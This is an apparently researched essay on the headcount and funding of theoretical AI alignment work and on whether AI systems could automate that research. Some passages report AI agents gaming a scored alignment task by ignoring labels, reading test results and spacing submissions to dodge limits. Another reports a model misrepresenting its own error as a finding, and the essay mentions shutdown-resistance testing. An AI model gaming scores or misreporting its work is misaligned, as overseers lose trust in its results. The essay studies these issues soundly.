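|---|---|---|
| Corrigibility theory | Goal specification | 1–10 |
| Other corrigibility work | Goal specification | 1–10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (Kosoy) | Goal specification | 3 |
| Natural abstractions | Ontology identification | 1–10 |
| High-actuation spaces | Ontology identification | 1–10 |
| Tiling agents (Demski) | Sharp capability generalization | 1–10 |
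| Heuristic explanations (ARC) | Theoretical guarantees | 1–10 |
| Asymptotic guarantees (UK AISI) | Theoretical guarantees | 5–10 |
| Subtotal for theory | | 14–73 |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Theoretical guarantees | 10–100 |
| Scientist AI (LawZero) | Theoretical guarantees | 1–10 |
| Brain-like AI safety (Byrnes) | Goal specification | 1–5 |
| Total | | 26–188 |

The entries match the problems only approximately. "High-actuation spaces", for example, is an attempt to describe an AI's goals independently of the hardware or network it runs on, which only partly overlaps with ontology identification. Demski's work on self-modification doesn't cover sudden jumps. For comparison, Arb Research estimated that more than 500 people work on adjusting current models' outputs.

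The estimates add up to between 26 and 188 FTE, but the true total is at either end only if every entry is at that end of its range. Most of the ranges span a factor of ten, so a reasonable central figure is the geometric mean of the two ends, which for 1 to 10 is √(1 × 10), or about 3. These central figures add up to about 29 FTE for the eight theory entries and 66 for all eleven. Of the 66, about 45 work on theoretical guarantees, 12 on goal specification, 6 on ontology identification and 3 on tiling agents. On these figures, at least seven people adjust current models for every one who works on the pessimists' problems.

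Nearly half of the 66 come from guaranteed safe AI, which has the widest range. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in category theory, formal verification and the integration of AI into society. Some of these people may not consider themselves alignment researchers, and many may be working on ordinary software since ARIA turned to cybersecurity.

### Errors in the headcount

Arb Research gave no estimate for agent foundations, the field MIRI left. It names eight people there but also lists Demski under tiling agents and Eisenstat under natural abstractions, so adding up its estimates leaves out at least six people. That group may have grown since Dovetail won its 2026 award.

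Some names also appear under more than one entry in the table. Wentworth and Lorell are under both natural abstractions and corrigibility theory, Dalrymple is under both asymptotic guarantees and guaranteed safe AI, and LawZero is under both guaranteed safe AI and Scientist AI. This doesn't inflate the total if Arb Research divided each person's time between the entries, but its researchers spent only about two hours on each entry, so they may have counted some people twice.

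Counting the people named gives a rough check on the estimate. The eight theory entries list 35 different people, and adding agent foundations brings the total to 41. The lists are incomplete, but they also include academics who spend only part of their time on alignment, so 41 could be too low or too high as a count of full-time work. Even so, a figure in the thirties or forties fits the central estimate of 29 better than either end of the range.

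LawZero has reported 15 staff, while Arb Research estimated that only 1 to 10 people work on the whole Scientist AI agenda. Some of LawZero's staff may not be researchers, and Arb may have counted others under guaranteed safe AI, but the simplest explanation is that its estimate was too low.

The estimates are also getting old. In September 2026 ARC had five full-time researchers, as many as Arb Research had named, but only Jacob Hilton and Victor Lecomte were in both groups. Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, two of the people listed under asymptotic guarantees, have left UK AISI for Resolution.

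Organisations' published staff information is more reliable than these estimates, although it covers less of the field. ARC has five researchers, MIRI has about four people who seem to do technical alignment work, and CORAL has two. Adding LawZero's 15 and the seven people on Resolution's founding team makes about 33. These five organisations alone exceed the lowest total in the table, and the count excludes Byrnes, Wentworth, Dovetail, ARIA's teams and anyone at a university.

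Resolution aims to have 40–80 FTE by mid-2028. Even 40 would exceed the central estimate for all eight theory entries. But more researchers from UK AISI and Timaeus are joining its founders, so part of its growth will come from people who already work on alignment. Resolution is interested in agent foundations and ARC's kind of research, among other areas, but which ones it takes up depends on the research directors it can hire.

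The total depends more on which research is counted than on any of these errors. Arb Research lists four other areas that a less strict reader might include. They are mild optimisation, which has an AI settle for a good enough result to try to avoid Goodhart's law (10–50 FTE); the study of abrupt changes during training (10–50); extracting what a model knows but does not report (20–40); and safer reinforcement learning (20–70). Adding all four would raise the total to between 86 and 398. Much of this research uses current models, so whether to count it depends largely on whether superhuman AI will develop gradually from them.

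Another problem is that Arb Research mostly finds legible work, meaning research whose problem and criteria for success outsiders can readily assess. It describes this as work that people can already write a paper about, and says it usually misses anything earlier. Someone who has spent two years trying to define manipulation without publishing would probably not appear. This gap matters more here than it would in most fields, because much of the pessimists' agenda consists of problems that nobody has yet stated precisely.

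### The Alignment Project

The largest open competition for this kind of research has been the Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025 with a little over £15 million from governments, companies and charities. UK AISI announced the first awards in February 2026, in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, along with another £12 million that brought the total to £27 million. It had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one application in 13.

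OpenAI explains its contribution of about £5.6 million in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*. It argues that foundational, conceptual outside research that is "uncorrelated" with its own becomes especially important if today's dominant methods turn out not to scale. This is close to the pessimists' argument for theory, though OpenAI itself relies mostly on non-theoretical research.

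Individual awards ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. According to ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *ELLIS Institute PIs supported by UK government to research AI safety* (2026), its funding will pay for five full-time researchers for two years. If that is a single award, it provides at most £1 million for ten researcher-years, or £100,000 per researcher per year. At that rate, £27 million would pay 135 people for two years, about twice the central estimate in the headcount above. But some of the money will go to computing, and some to academics who would have had jobs anyway.

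How much of this research concerns the four problems is harder to establish. UK AISI, the Canadian research charity CIFAR and the recipients' own institutions have described ten of the awards in enough detail to classify them, and half of the ten are closest to theoretical guarantees:

- LawZero is developing its Scientist AI. One component proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning.
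- Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, so that people can better predict which of many possible networks it will produce. This might help with the quantity that LawZero's theorem leaves open, which is how much training favours dangerous predictors.
- Zhijing Jin in Toronto wants to use game theory to prove limits on misbehaviour when several AI agents work together.
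- Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta is estimating the probability of very rare failures. ARC has the same aim, but Jiang uses established statistical tools for rare events.
- Linglong Kong, also at Alberta, asks whether corrective training after release can be a trustworthy safeguard. UK AISI's safety case for debate depends on training of this kind.

*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) described the last three of these and one that is closest to ontology identification. In that project, Yonatan Kahn in Toronto will train networks on simulated particle-physics data. Kahn knows the quantities that generated the data, so he can check whether a network has learned them or only something that predicts equally well.

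Two awards fund work on AI systems' goals. Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes Benjamin Van Roy's plan for a general mathematical model of how training can produce a misaligned and catastrophically dangerous AI. It also describes a project led by John Duchi on the data an AI needs to reflect people's honest preferences. Van Roy's project is much closer to what worries pessimists, since the better preference data Duchi's project seeks would also improve an ordinary chatbot.

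The last two do not fit any of the four problems well. Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the economics of incentives to the rules around AI systems, including what a system should remember or forget. The researchers in Tübingen are studying whether models can tell when someone is testing them. That bears on how reliable alignment tests are, but they aren't trying to explain why alignment might fail as models become more capable.

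None of the ten is mainly about sharp capability generalization. The ten are only a sixth of the awards, and institutions choose which projects to publicise, so the proportions may not hold for the other 50. The classification is also generous, and a strict pessimist might accept only LawZero's and Van Roy's projects as attempts to deal with superhuman AI.

UK AISI said in February that applications for a second round would open in the summer, and its *Our priority research areas* repeated this. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Several people have left the team that ran the first round, which may be part of the reason. UK AISI's *Grants* describes a Challenge Fund that pays up to £200,000 per project, but the fund covers AI security in general, including cyberattacks and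 misuse.

### Resolution and the other large grants

A single grant has since exceeded the Alignment Project's funding. In July 2026, Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reported $108 million in basic funding and another $52 million that depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power Resolution needs. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026).

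The sum is large partly because Resolution wants to automate research. It plans to spend heavily on AI models that help with proofs and experiments, and to pay researchers well above the usual rates at nonprofits and universities. So $160 million will fund fewer researchers than it would at a typical independent theorist's pay. Resolution has also set aside a small part of the basic funding for grants to other alignment researchers and shared services for the field.

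ARIA's Safeguarded AI is the next largest programme, with a budget of £59 million according to EA Crux Project's *Theoretical Foundations*, part of a wiki compiled from other sources. That figure overstates its alignment funding, because the programme now mainly builds tools for checking software. LawZero has raised roughly $30 million. Arb Research lists LawZero's backers as ARIA, the Gates Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving, Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences.

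These sums overlap. ARIA has helped fund LawZero and the Alignment Project as well as its own programme, and LawZero also has an award from the Alignment Project. The people overlap too. The British government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's founder, on the Alignment Project's advisory board. Expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed applications to the project.

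Coefficient Giving also opened a call for technical safety research in 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, the call was for $40 million across 21 research areas, an average of $1.9 million per area. An even split is unlikely, and critics have complained that Coefficient's recent technical grants favour evaluations over alignment research. Probably only a small part of this money went to the four problems.

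### Small grants to theorists

Independent theorists receive much less money. Dovetail, Eisenstat, Payor and AFFINE together received $1.93 million in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, about 1.2% of Resolution's full grant.

The Long-Term Future Fund supports individuals and small projects. Arb Research's review lists it as a funder of work on sparse autoencoders and on AIs that supervise other AIs, but not of any of the eight theory entries. The review names funders for only two of the eight, Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda and asymptotic guarantees. That is partly because the review is incomplete, since Eisenstat clearly has money for work that comes under natural abstractions, one of the other six. Kosoy's appeal for a third salary failed even though the review names four institutional funders for the agenda.

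### The money by problem

The table groups the main grants by problem. The last column covers both the sum and how closely the work fits the problem. Adding the rows together would overstate the total, because some of the money appears twice.

| Problem | Funder and recipient | Sum | Duration | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal specification | Alignment Project: Van Roy, and Duchi's team | £50,000 to £1 million each | Unknown | Low on the sum, mixed on fit |
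| Goal specification | Astera Institute: Byrnes | Unknown | Since August 2022 | High on fit |
| Ontology identification | Survival and Flourishing Fund: Eisenstat | $500,000 | 2026 round | High |
| Ontology identification | Alignment Project: Kahn | $165,000 a year | One year, possibly two | High on the sum, low on fit |
| Sharp capability generalization | Survival and Flourishing Fund: Payor | $207,000 | 2026 round | High on the sum, low on fit |
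| Theoretical guarantees | ARIA: Safeguarded AI | £59 million | Several years | Medium on the sum, low on fit since 2025 |
| Theoretical guarantees | Several donors: LawZero | About $30 million | Unknown | Medium on the sum, high on fit |
| Theoretical guarantees | Alignment Project: Jin, Jiang and Kong | $165,000 a year each | One year, possibly two | High on the sum, medium on fit |
| Several | Coefficient Giving: Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million | Unknown | High on the sum, medium on fit |
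| Several | Alignment Project: all 60 awards | £27 million | One or two years where known | High on the sum, low on fit |
| Several | Survival and Flourishing Fund: Dovetail and AFFINE | $1.2 million | 2026 round | High |
| Several | Coefficient Giving: 2025 call | $40 million | One call | Low |

ARIA's programme, the Alignment Project, LawZero and the four theory recipients from the Survival and Flourishing Fund come to roughly $150 million, at about $1.35 to the pound. Resolution brings the total to $260 million, or $310 million if it meets the conditions for the rest of its grant. These are commitments over several years, and they include a lot of work that pessimists would not count.

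The money is distributed even less evenly than the people. Work on theoretical guarantees has more than $100 million in dedicated funding from ARIA and LawZero. Ontology identification has well under $1 million in grants of known size. For sharp capability generalization, the only such grant is Payor's, which funds work on a neighbouring problem. Resolution could change this, since its researchers from Timaeus study how abilities develop during training.

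Much of the total also depends on one source. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. It has also supported LawZero and Kosoy's agenda, and it paid for Arb Research's review. Its main donors have long been Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also provided most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund money counted here. If Resolution receives its full grant, about half of the $310 million will have come from Coefficient Giving and Moskovitz.

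Resolution hopes to attract other donors once it has results. Many of the Alignment Project's researchers may need new money sooner. The awards with a known length last one or two years, so they will run out by about early 2028. UK AISI has not announced a programme to replace them.

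## Would more people and money speed the work up?

More funding for this research is worthwhile only if the much larger effort on current models leaves work for it to do. Reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, suggest that it does. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe unnoticed misalignment. Even so, the company raised its misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists.

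Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but redacted nothing.

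A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also cited a model's limited capabilities, in that case Claude Opus 4's. Models are becoming less limited. In June METR (2026) thought that Claude Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. But 38 of METR's hardest software tasks had been too easy to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. By November METR had access to much more of Anthropic's private data, and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that July's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

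The hundreds of people who work on current models have not yet produced methods that METR would trust with a much more capable system. This is a reason to want better methods, though a funder could reasonably respond by paying for monitoring instead of theory.

### The chance of finishing in time

MIRI's leaders gave up on agent foundations because they didn't expect results soon enough. They could still have thought the research worth doing, even if it was a poor use of MIRI's own money. In a discussion of the decision, someone at MIRI said that they personally considered the research's existence "net-positive".

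About a decade of work left the core problems open, which is the obvious reason for low hopes. How strong this evidence is depends on how hard the problems seemed at the start. Suppose, very crudely, that the chance of a solution is the same every year. A team like MIRI's that would need five years on average has only a 14% chance of failing for ten years. The chance rises to 82% if the team would need fifty years on average, and to 99% if it would need a thousand. The decade is therefore strong evidence against a quick solution, but it barely helps to decide between fifty years and a thousand. MIRI also put its main effort elsewhere from 2017, so the theorists had its full support for less than a decade.

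The difference between fifty years and a thousand matters a great deal to a funder. Soares thinks humanity probably has less than ten years left. A team that needs fifty years on average has an 18% chance of succeeding within ten, and doubling its speed would raise that to 33%. For a team that needs a thousand, doubling the speed would only raise the chance from 1% to 2%. Doubling the number of researchers would probably less than double the speed. If speed grew with the square root of their number, twice as many researchers would raise the 18% chance to 25%.

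A pause in AI development makes researchers more valuable, up to a point. Adding a twenty-year pause to the ten years raises the fifty-year team's chance to 45%, or 70% at double speed. Doubling the speed therefore adds 25 percentage points, compared with 15 without the pause. If nobody is working on the problem, a pause of any length adds nothing. Critics of MIRI's strategy made much the same point in 2024. One proposed maximising the product of the delay and the rate of alignment insights. Another pointed out that people with enhanced intelligence would benefit from as much earlier work as possible, even if the plan is to wait for them to take over the work.

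MIRI can use the same arithmetic in its defence. Stewart (2024) wrote in the *April 2024 Newsletter* that MIRI's leaders hoped for agreements to halt frontier development "for a very long time". With an extra two centuries, the fifty-year team would have a 98.5% chance of success at its original speed, so faster progress now would hardly matter. Institutions could also train new researchers during the halt. But a short pause seems easier to agree on than a long one, and a two-year pause would end before most newcomers had learned the field. The case for hiring theorists now is therefore strongest if any pause is likely to be short, or if there is likely to be only a brief period when AI can do much of the research but is not yet dangerous. One supporter of the MIRI team wanted theory to be ready for such a period.

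### Whether mathematicians would be more useful elsewhere

Expanding theory could also take people away from machine learning safety. Defenders of mathematical safety research have argued that this loss is small, because people who are good at the mathematics are often less suited to experiments on neural networks. They add that language-model safety is no longer badly short of money. Theory is also cheap, since it needs few programmers and little computing power.

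The careers of people doing this work partly support that argument. Kosoy thinks making language models safer is not a viable route to aligned AI, so she is unlikely to switch to that work. But Brill went from astrophysics to studying neural networks, and two researchers who worked on the debate theorem are now at Google DeepMind. The Fields Institute, a mathematics centre in Toronto, has advertised two-year jobs for mathematicians to help interpret neural networks. If pure theory expanded, it would compete for some of the same graduates.

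Another argument is that experimenters often investigate problems that theorists identified years earlier. For example, MIRI's researchers described the shutdown problem in 2015, and by 2026 others were testing whether frontier language models resist being switched off. The theorists didn't solve the problem, but they gave the experimenters something to look for. This is a better argument for paying people to find new problems than for paying more people to extend existing theorems.

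Some supporters go further and say the stakes are so high that even a tiny chance of success justifies the money. That argument would justify almost any research on AI risk, so it doesn't help a funder choose. It also leaves out the possibility that the research could do harm. Defenders consider mathematical work among the least likely kinds of safety research to speed up AI, but one reader who thinks about agent foundations was less sure. He had kept several ideas private for more than a year because they seemed relevant to making AI more capable, and he wondered how anyone could know in advance whether a theory of planning would help to build better planners.

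### The shortage of mentors

Bagiński and Roberts described an "influx of applications" in *Applications open for the Online wing of the AFFINE Superintelligence Alignment Seminar*, so people who want to learn the field do not seem scarce. Mentors are harder to find. Before the seminar, AFFINE announced ten confirmed mentors in addition to its two full-time ones, but only three of the ten appear in the list of 19 it published afterwards. The other seven may have had ordinary reasons for being absent, or given a talk online without being counted. Still, *AFFINE event prep*, a funding request the organisers posted on Manifund after the seminar, lists contacting mentors first among the next steps.

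A shortage of mentors limits how quickly more funding can increase the number of researchers. Suppose ten experienced theorists can each train one apprentice at a time, training takes four years, and half of the apprentices can then train others. Fifteen people would be able to teach after four years, and about 34 after twelve. At $10,000 a month each, the first ten apprentices would cost $1.2 million a year, which is small compared with the largest recent grants. Doubling the budget would not speed up training unless it freed the theorists to teach more.

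If each theorist could train three people at a time, there would be about 156 theorists after twelve years. AFFINE hopes to get some of this effect by having participants teach each other. Its organisers also think that apprenticeship discourages the independence a future theorist needs. They may be right, but nobody knows yet whether people who learned mainly from other newcomers go on to do good research. Mentoring also takes research time from people such as Demski and Kosoy.

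### Whether funding favours the wrong questions

AFFINE's organisers believe that money and status draw newcomers away from foundational questions. Funders and colleagues reward work that is easy to evaluate, and most training programmes expect a result within months. The field has not settled how to state its problems, so newcomers can only meet that deadline by accepting someone else's statement of them. As a result, people who might have done foundational work choose easier, less important problems.

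The pressure to produce presentable results is real. The organisers saw participants in their own seminar give in to it, and concluded that people don't believe a promise that nobody will judge their output. It is less clear that many of these newcomers would do useful foundational work without the pressure, and no programme has yet shown that they would.

Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes the stronger claim that work on highly legible problems does little to reduce existential risk and may increase it. Dai uses a different definition, calling a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they probably won't allow an AI to be released until someone solves it. Dai argues that solving such a problem can therefore lead to an earlier release, while problems they don't understand remain unsolved.

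Recent events support part of this. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning to improve safety after a wave of misalignment incidents. If visible failures slow companies down, fixing them may well speed companies up again. But this only does harm if nobody finds the hidden problems before companies deploy their systems, and incidents sometimes expose overlooked problems. One reader who agreed with much of Dai's post was not very worried that progress on legible problems would give people false confidence. Another, commenting on *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, thought that alignment work at AI companies is almost by definition on legible problems, but would make an exception for people who help their colleagues understand the illegible ones.

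Illegible work is hard to fund because outsiders struggle to tell whether it is making progress. In their account of the AFFINE seminar, the organisers said the best measure of success would be how freely participants had learned to think. They admitted they couldn't measure this, but said they believed they had achieved it and pointed to the number of whiteboards participants had filled. A donor who doesn't know the field can't tell whether those whiteboards contained good ideas.

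Suppose one proposal in ten is good. If reviewers can judge legible proposals well, approving 95% of the good ones and 5% of the bad ones, then 68% of the legible projects they fund will be good. If they approve 70% of good illegible proposals and 30% of bad ones, only 21% of the illegible projects they fund will be good. To justify the same spending, a success in illegible work would have to be worth more than three times as much as a success in legible work. Many pessimists would say it is worth far more than that, because they doubt that most legible work will help with superhuman AI at all. They could be right, but a funder who accepts this still needs some way to notice if the money is being wasted.

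Cotra writes that it is hard to tell whether companies have simply trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks. A funder who pays only for better scores could therefore get much higher scores from models that may not be any better aligned.

UK AISI tried to make neglected problems easier for outsiders to work on. In its call for proposals, the Alignment Project said it had deliberately focused on areas it thought the AI safety community "currently underrates". It arranged its questions by discipline, roughly from most theoretical to most empirical, so researchers could go straight to their own field. It also welcomed projects on unlisted problems. The call is good evidence against the idea that large funders avoid theory.

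But it doesn't fully answer the complaint from AFFINE's organisers that progress is mostly limited to problems that can be stated in the language of another science. A complexity theorist can respond to a question about debate, for example, because somebody has already turned it into complexity theory. UK AISI acknowledged that its list was uneven. It said more about debate and similar methods largely because its own teams and collaborators had worked on them.

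### Money, people or ideas

If money is the main shortage, good researchers should be going without it. Kosoy's failed appeal for a third salary fits this, as does the time that Demski spent applying for grants and jobs after leaving MIRI. AFFINE's estimates suggest that a modest sum could make a large difference. In AFFINE's appeal for its first seminar, the organisers estimated what share of the full plan's value each level of funding would achieve:

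| Total funding | What it would pay for | Share of full value | Value of each extra $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Bagiński can keep working on the plan | 6% | 3 points |
| $130,000 | Not specified | 9% | 0.3 points |
| $180,000 | Seminar | 44% | 7 points |
| $240,000 | Seminar and minimal fellowship | 70% | 4.3 points |
| $1,616,000 | Seminar and full fellowship | 100% | 0.2 points |

By this estimate, a grant that fell $50,000 short of the seminar's cost would have achieved little, and each dollar above $240,000 would have been worth about a twentieth as much as each dollar just below it. The organisers made these estimates while raising money, so the overall pattern is more informative than the exact numbers. It suggests that small projects can badly need money and still be unable to use very large grants well.

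If the shortage were of people instead, money would be on offer with nobody suitable to take it. Something like this happened to MIRI with its Visible Thoughts Project, which aimed to build a dataset for training models to show more of their inner workings. According to Harlan Stewart in *MIRI's May 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI had hoped that a bounty of more than $1 million would attract someone who could build an organisation. It closed the project after two and a half years. This is weak evidence about theorists, because the project mainly needed a manager, and few people can afford to build an organisation in the hope of winning a prize. Resolution's grant is a better test, since part of it depends on how well hiring goes. If Resolution offers high salaries and still can't fill its research posts, more money will not help much.

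The Alignment Project could provide the most direct evidence about whether more money would speed the work up. UK AISI could follow up the 41 shortlisted applications it didn't fund, and compare the applicants who narrowly missed funding with those who narrowly got it. If the rejected researchers dropped their projects while the funded ones got useful results, money was holding the work back. If most of the rejected researchers did the same work anyway, the grants changed less than they seemed to. The groups would be small, but UK AISI already knows who applied and how the reviewers rated them.

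AFFINE could test the value of mentors in a similar way by filling its planned fellowship at random from people it considers about equally promising. A few years later, it could compare the research of those it chose with the research of those it didn't. If it simply chose the people it considered best, nobody could tell whether they did well because of the mentoring or because they were better to begin with.

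A shortage of ideas is the hardest to detect, because it would show up only if capable theorists had secure funding, experienced colleagues and several years, and still made little progress. Few people have had those conditions since MIRI's team broke up. Eisenstat comes closest, and he has produced a new theory of concepts, although its usefulness for real AI systems is uncertain. Dovetail's recent award could provide another case if funders renew it, but a single year would be too short to judge, since even a good theorist might spend most of it working out what the problem is.

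## Can AI systems supply the missing researchers?

If good theorists are scarce and take years to train, AI systems might do some of their work. By late 2026 they were solving famous problems in mathematics. On 24 November OpenAI released an AI-generated proof about how fast a computer can multiply two large square matrices (tables of numbers). For n-by-n matrices, the schoolbook method takes about n³ operations, and decades of human work had cut this to about n^2.37. The AI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, as Andreas Maier (2026) explained in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. Many researchers had expected it to be 2. With an exponent of 9/4, doubling n for very large matrices multiplies the work by about 4.8, compared with 8 for the schoolbook method.

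A day earlier, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted an algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. Suppose a council wants to connect all its villages by cable as cheaply as possible and has a price for every possible link. Their algorithm finds the cheapest network without making random choices, in a number of steps proportional to the number of possible links. Finding such an algorithm had been an open problem for decades. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) quoted their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI". The AI was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, and Khanna, Putterman and Song verified, simplified and clarified the result.

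Both problems were precisely stated before any AI worked on them. Everyone agreed on what counts as an operation and what makes a network the cheapest. People can also check both answers. OpenAI wrote the exponent result in Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step, and Khanna, Putterman and Song checked their algorithm themselves. When a reliable check exists, an AI can try many ideas and discard the ones that fail, and developers can reward it in training for the ones that work.

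### Which alignment problems have a precise statement

Parts of the alignment agendas already look like this, including the work on regret bounds, estimates for random networks, and when one agent's concepts carry over to another agent. But each of the four problems also includes other kinds of questions.

| Problem | A question an AI could work on now | What people would have to settle first |
|---|---|---|
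| Goal specification | Can an efficient algorithm match Appel and Kosoy's regret bound? | What counts as manipulating someone |
| Ontology identification | How large can translation errors be when concepts only roughly meet the conditions? | What a concept is, and whether fairness or consent meets the conditions |
| Sharp capability generalization | Does Payor's result about successors extend to agents that reason with probabilities? | What it means for a trained system to have a goal and to keep it |
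| Theoretical guarantees | Do errors in estimates for random networks grow with depth as Wu and colleagues conjecture? | What counts as harm, and what a proof may assume about the world or a human judge |

The question about successors is the least precise in the middle column because Demski is still working out what it should mean to trust a successor. ARC's matching sampling principle also needs more definition, since ARC hasn't settled on a formal language for the advice it describes.

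No proof can settle the questions in the last column. Suppose a company asks an AI to prove that an assistant never manipulates its users. If "manipulate" means saying something false, the AI might soon find a valid proof, but the assistant could still talk people into almost anything by choosing which true facts to mention. If it means saying anything that changes what a person wants, every useful assistant will count as manipulative. Somebody has to find a definition in between and justify the belief that it covers the cases that matter.

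### Research with a score to improve

Anthropic has tested how well AI can do alignment research when progress has a clear measure. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 a problem that stands in for people supervising machines smarter than themselves. A small model labels training examples, often wrongly, and Claude has to train a larger model using those labels. The score is the share of the performance gap between the two models that the training recovers. Suppose the small model picks the better of two chat replies 60% of the time, and the large one would manage 80% if trained on correct labels. A large model that reaches 70% using the small model's labels then scores 0.5.

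Two of the human researchers spent seven days adjusting four known methods and reached a score of 0.23. In five more days, the AI agents reached 0.97. In the example, those scores correspond to 64.6% and 79.4%. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could submit ideas without limit to a server that held the correct labels and scored each submission. They worked for a total of 800 hours, several times what two people can work in a week, and cost about $18,000.

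The agents' methods worked less well elsewhere. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics problems and 0.47 on coding, still double the human result. The second-best scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the coding results worse. When Wen and colleagues tried a leading method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training systems, any improvement was too small to distinguish from noise. They tested only one method, with a simple way of scoring, but they also concluded that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of particular models and datasets. The unexplained multiplier from the Alignment Research Center's contest raises the same doubt.

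Some agents also cheated. One noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics problem was usually right, so it told the large model to choose that answer and ignored the labels. Another was supposed to predict whether pieces of code were correct, but ran them against tests and read off the results. Wen and colleagues found that a limit on submissions prevented cheating only if it was extremely strict, such as ten in hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents spaced out their submissions and still cheated.

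Copies of one model may also bring less variety than the same number of researchers. Each of the nine agents began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In a run without these suggestions, the agents quickly settled on similar ideas. They still scored almost three times the human result, but they progressed much more slowly. In a field where nobody knows which approach is right, thousands of copies pursuing the same few ideas would add much less than their number suggests.

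Anthropic says it chose a problem unusually well suited to automation, and that most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success. In its next trial, Anthropic had Claude train models to do better on public benchmarks for failures such as deception and flattery. That may well improve current products, but success was again measured by a score.

A narrower skill is choosing which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and it measures all of these except picking problems. In eight AI research tasks, a model proposed experiments and a second AI, the same in every run, carried them out. Each run could use up to 40 hours of computing on one high-end chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt at each task, drawn from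 24 experts who worked under the same limits and had no AI help in choosing experiments. A model that needs 10 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 20 is twice as efficient.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval: 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The leading models' efficiency, or how fast they reach a good result, has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. But the quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only every 14.6 months and is not accelerating.

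Jaffe and Sherburn point out that the tasks in TasteVal are easy to verify and give quick feedback. A researcher in agent foundations choosing between two definitions of an agent gets no score after a few hours. A bad choice might become apparent only years later, when a theorem based on it turns out not to apply to real systems.

### Research without a score

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work, such as planning research projects, analysing data and designing graphics. The staff graded each result against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task to the model.

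Hong, Burnham and Bye reported in *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026) that the best two models averaged 65% in the first round. These models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A colleague who knew the subject would spot the mistake, but someone who relied on the write-up might miss it.

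*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six newer models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which had supplied the ideas for the spanning tree algorithm, averaged 65%. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, which would be a 17-point improvement on its predecessor's score three weeks earlier if the grading stayed the same. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by humans, which is a problem for any plan to have AIs judge AI research.

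The previous version of Astra was also unusually strong in mathematics. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that it scored a record 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 for software, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Owen (2026) reports early evidence in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI cannot yet automate AI research and development as a whole.

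Choosing what to study seems to be harder for models than designing the study. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions.

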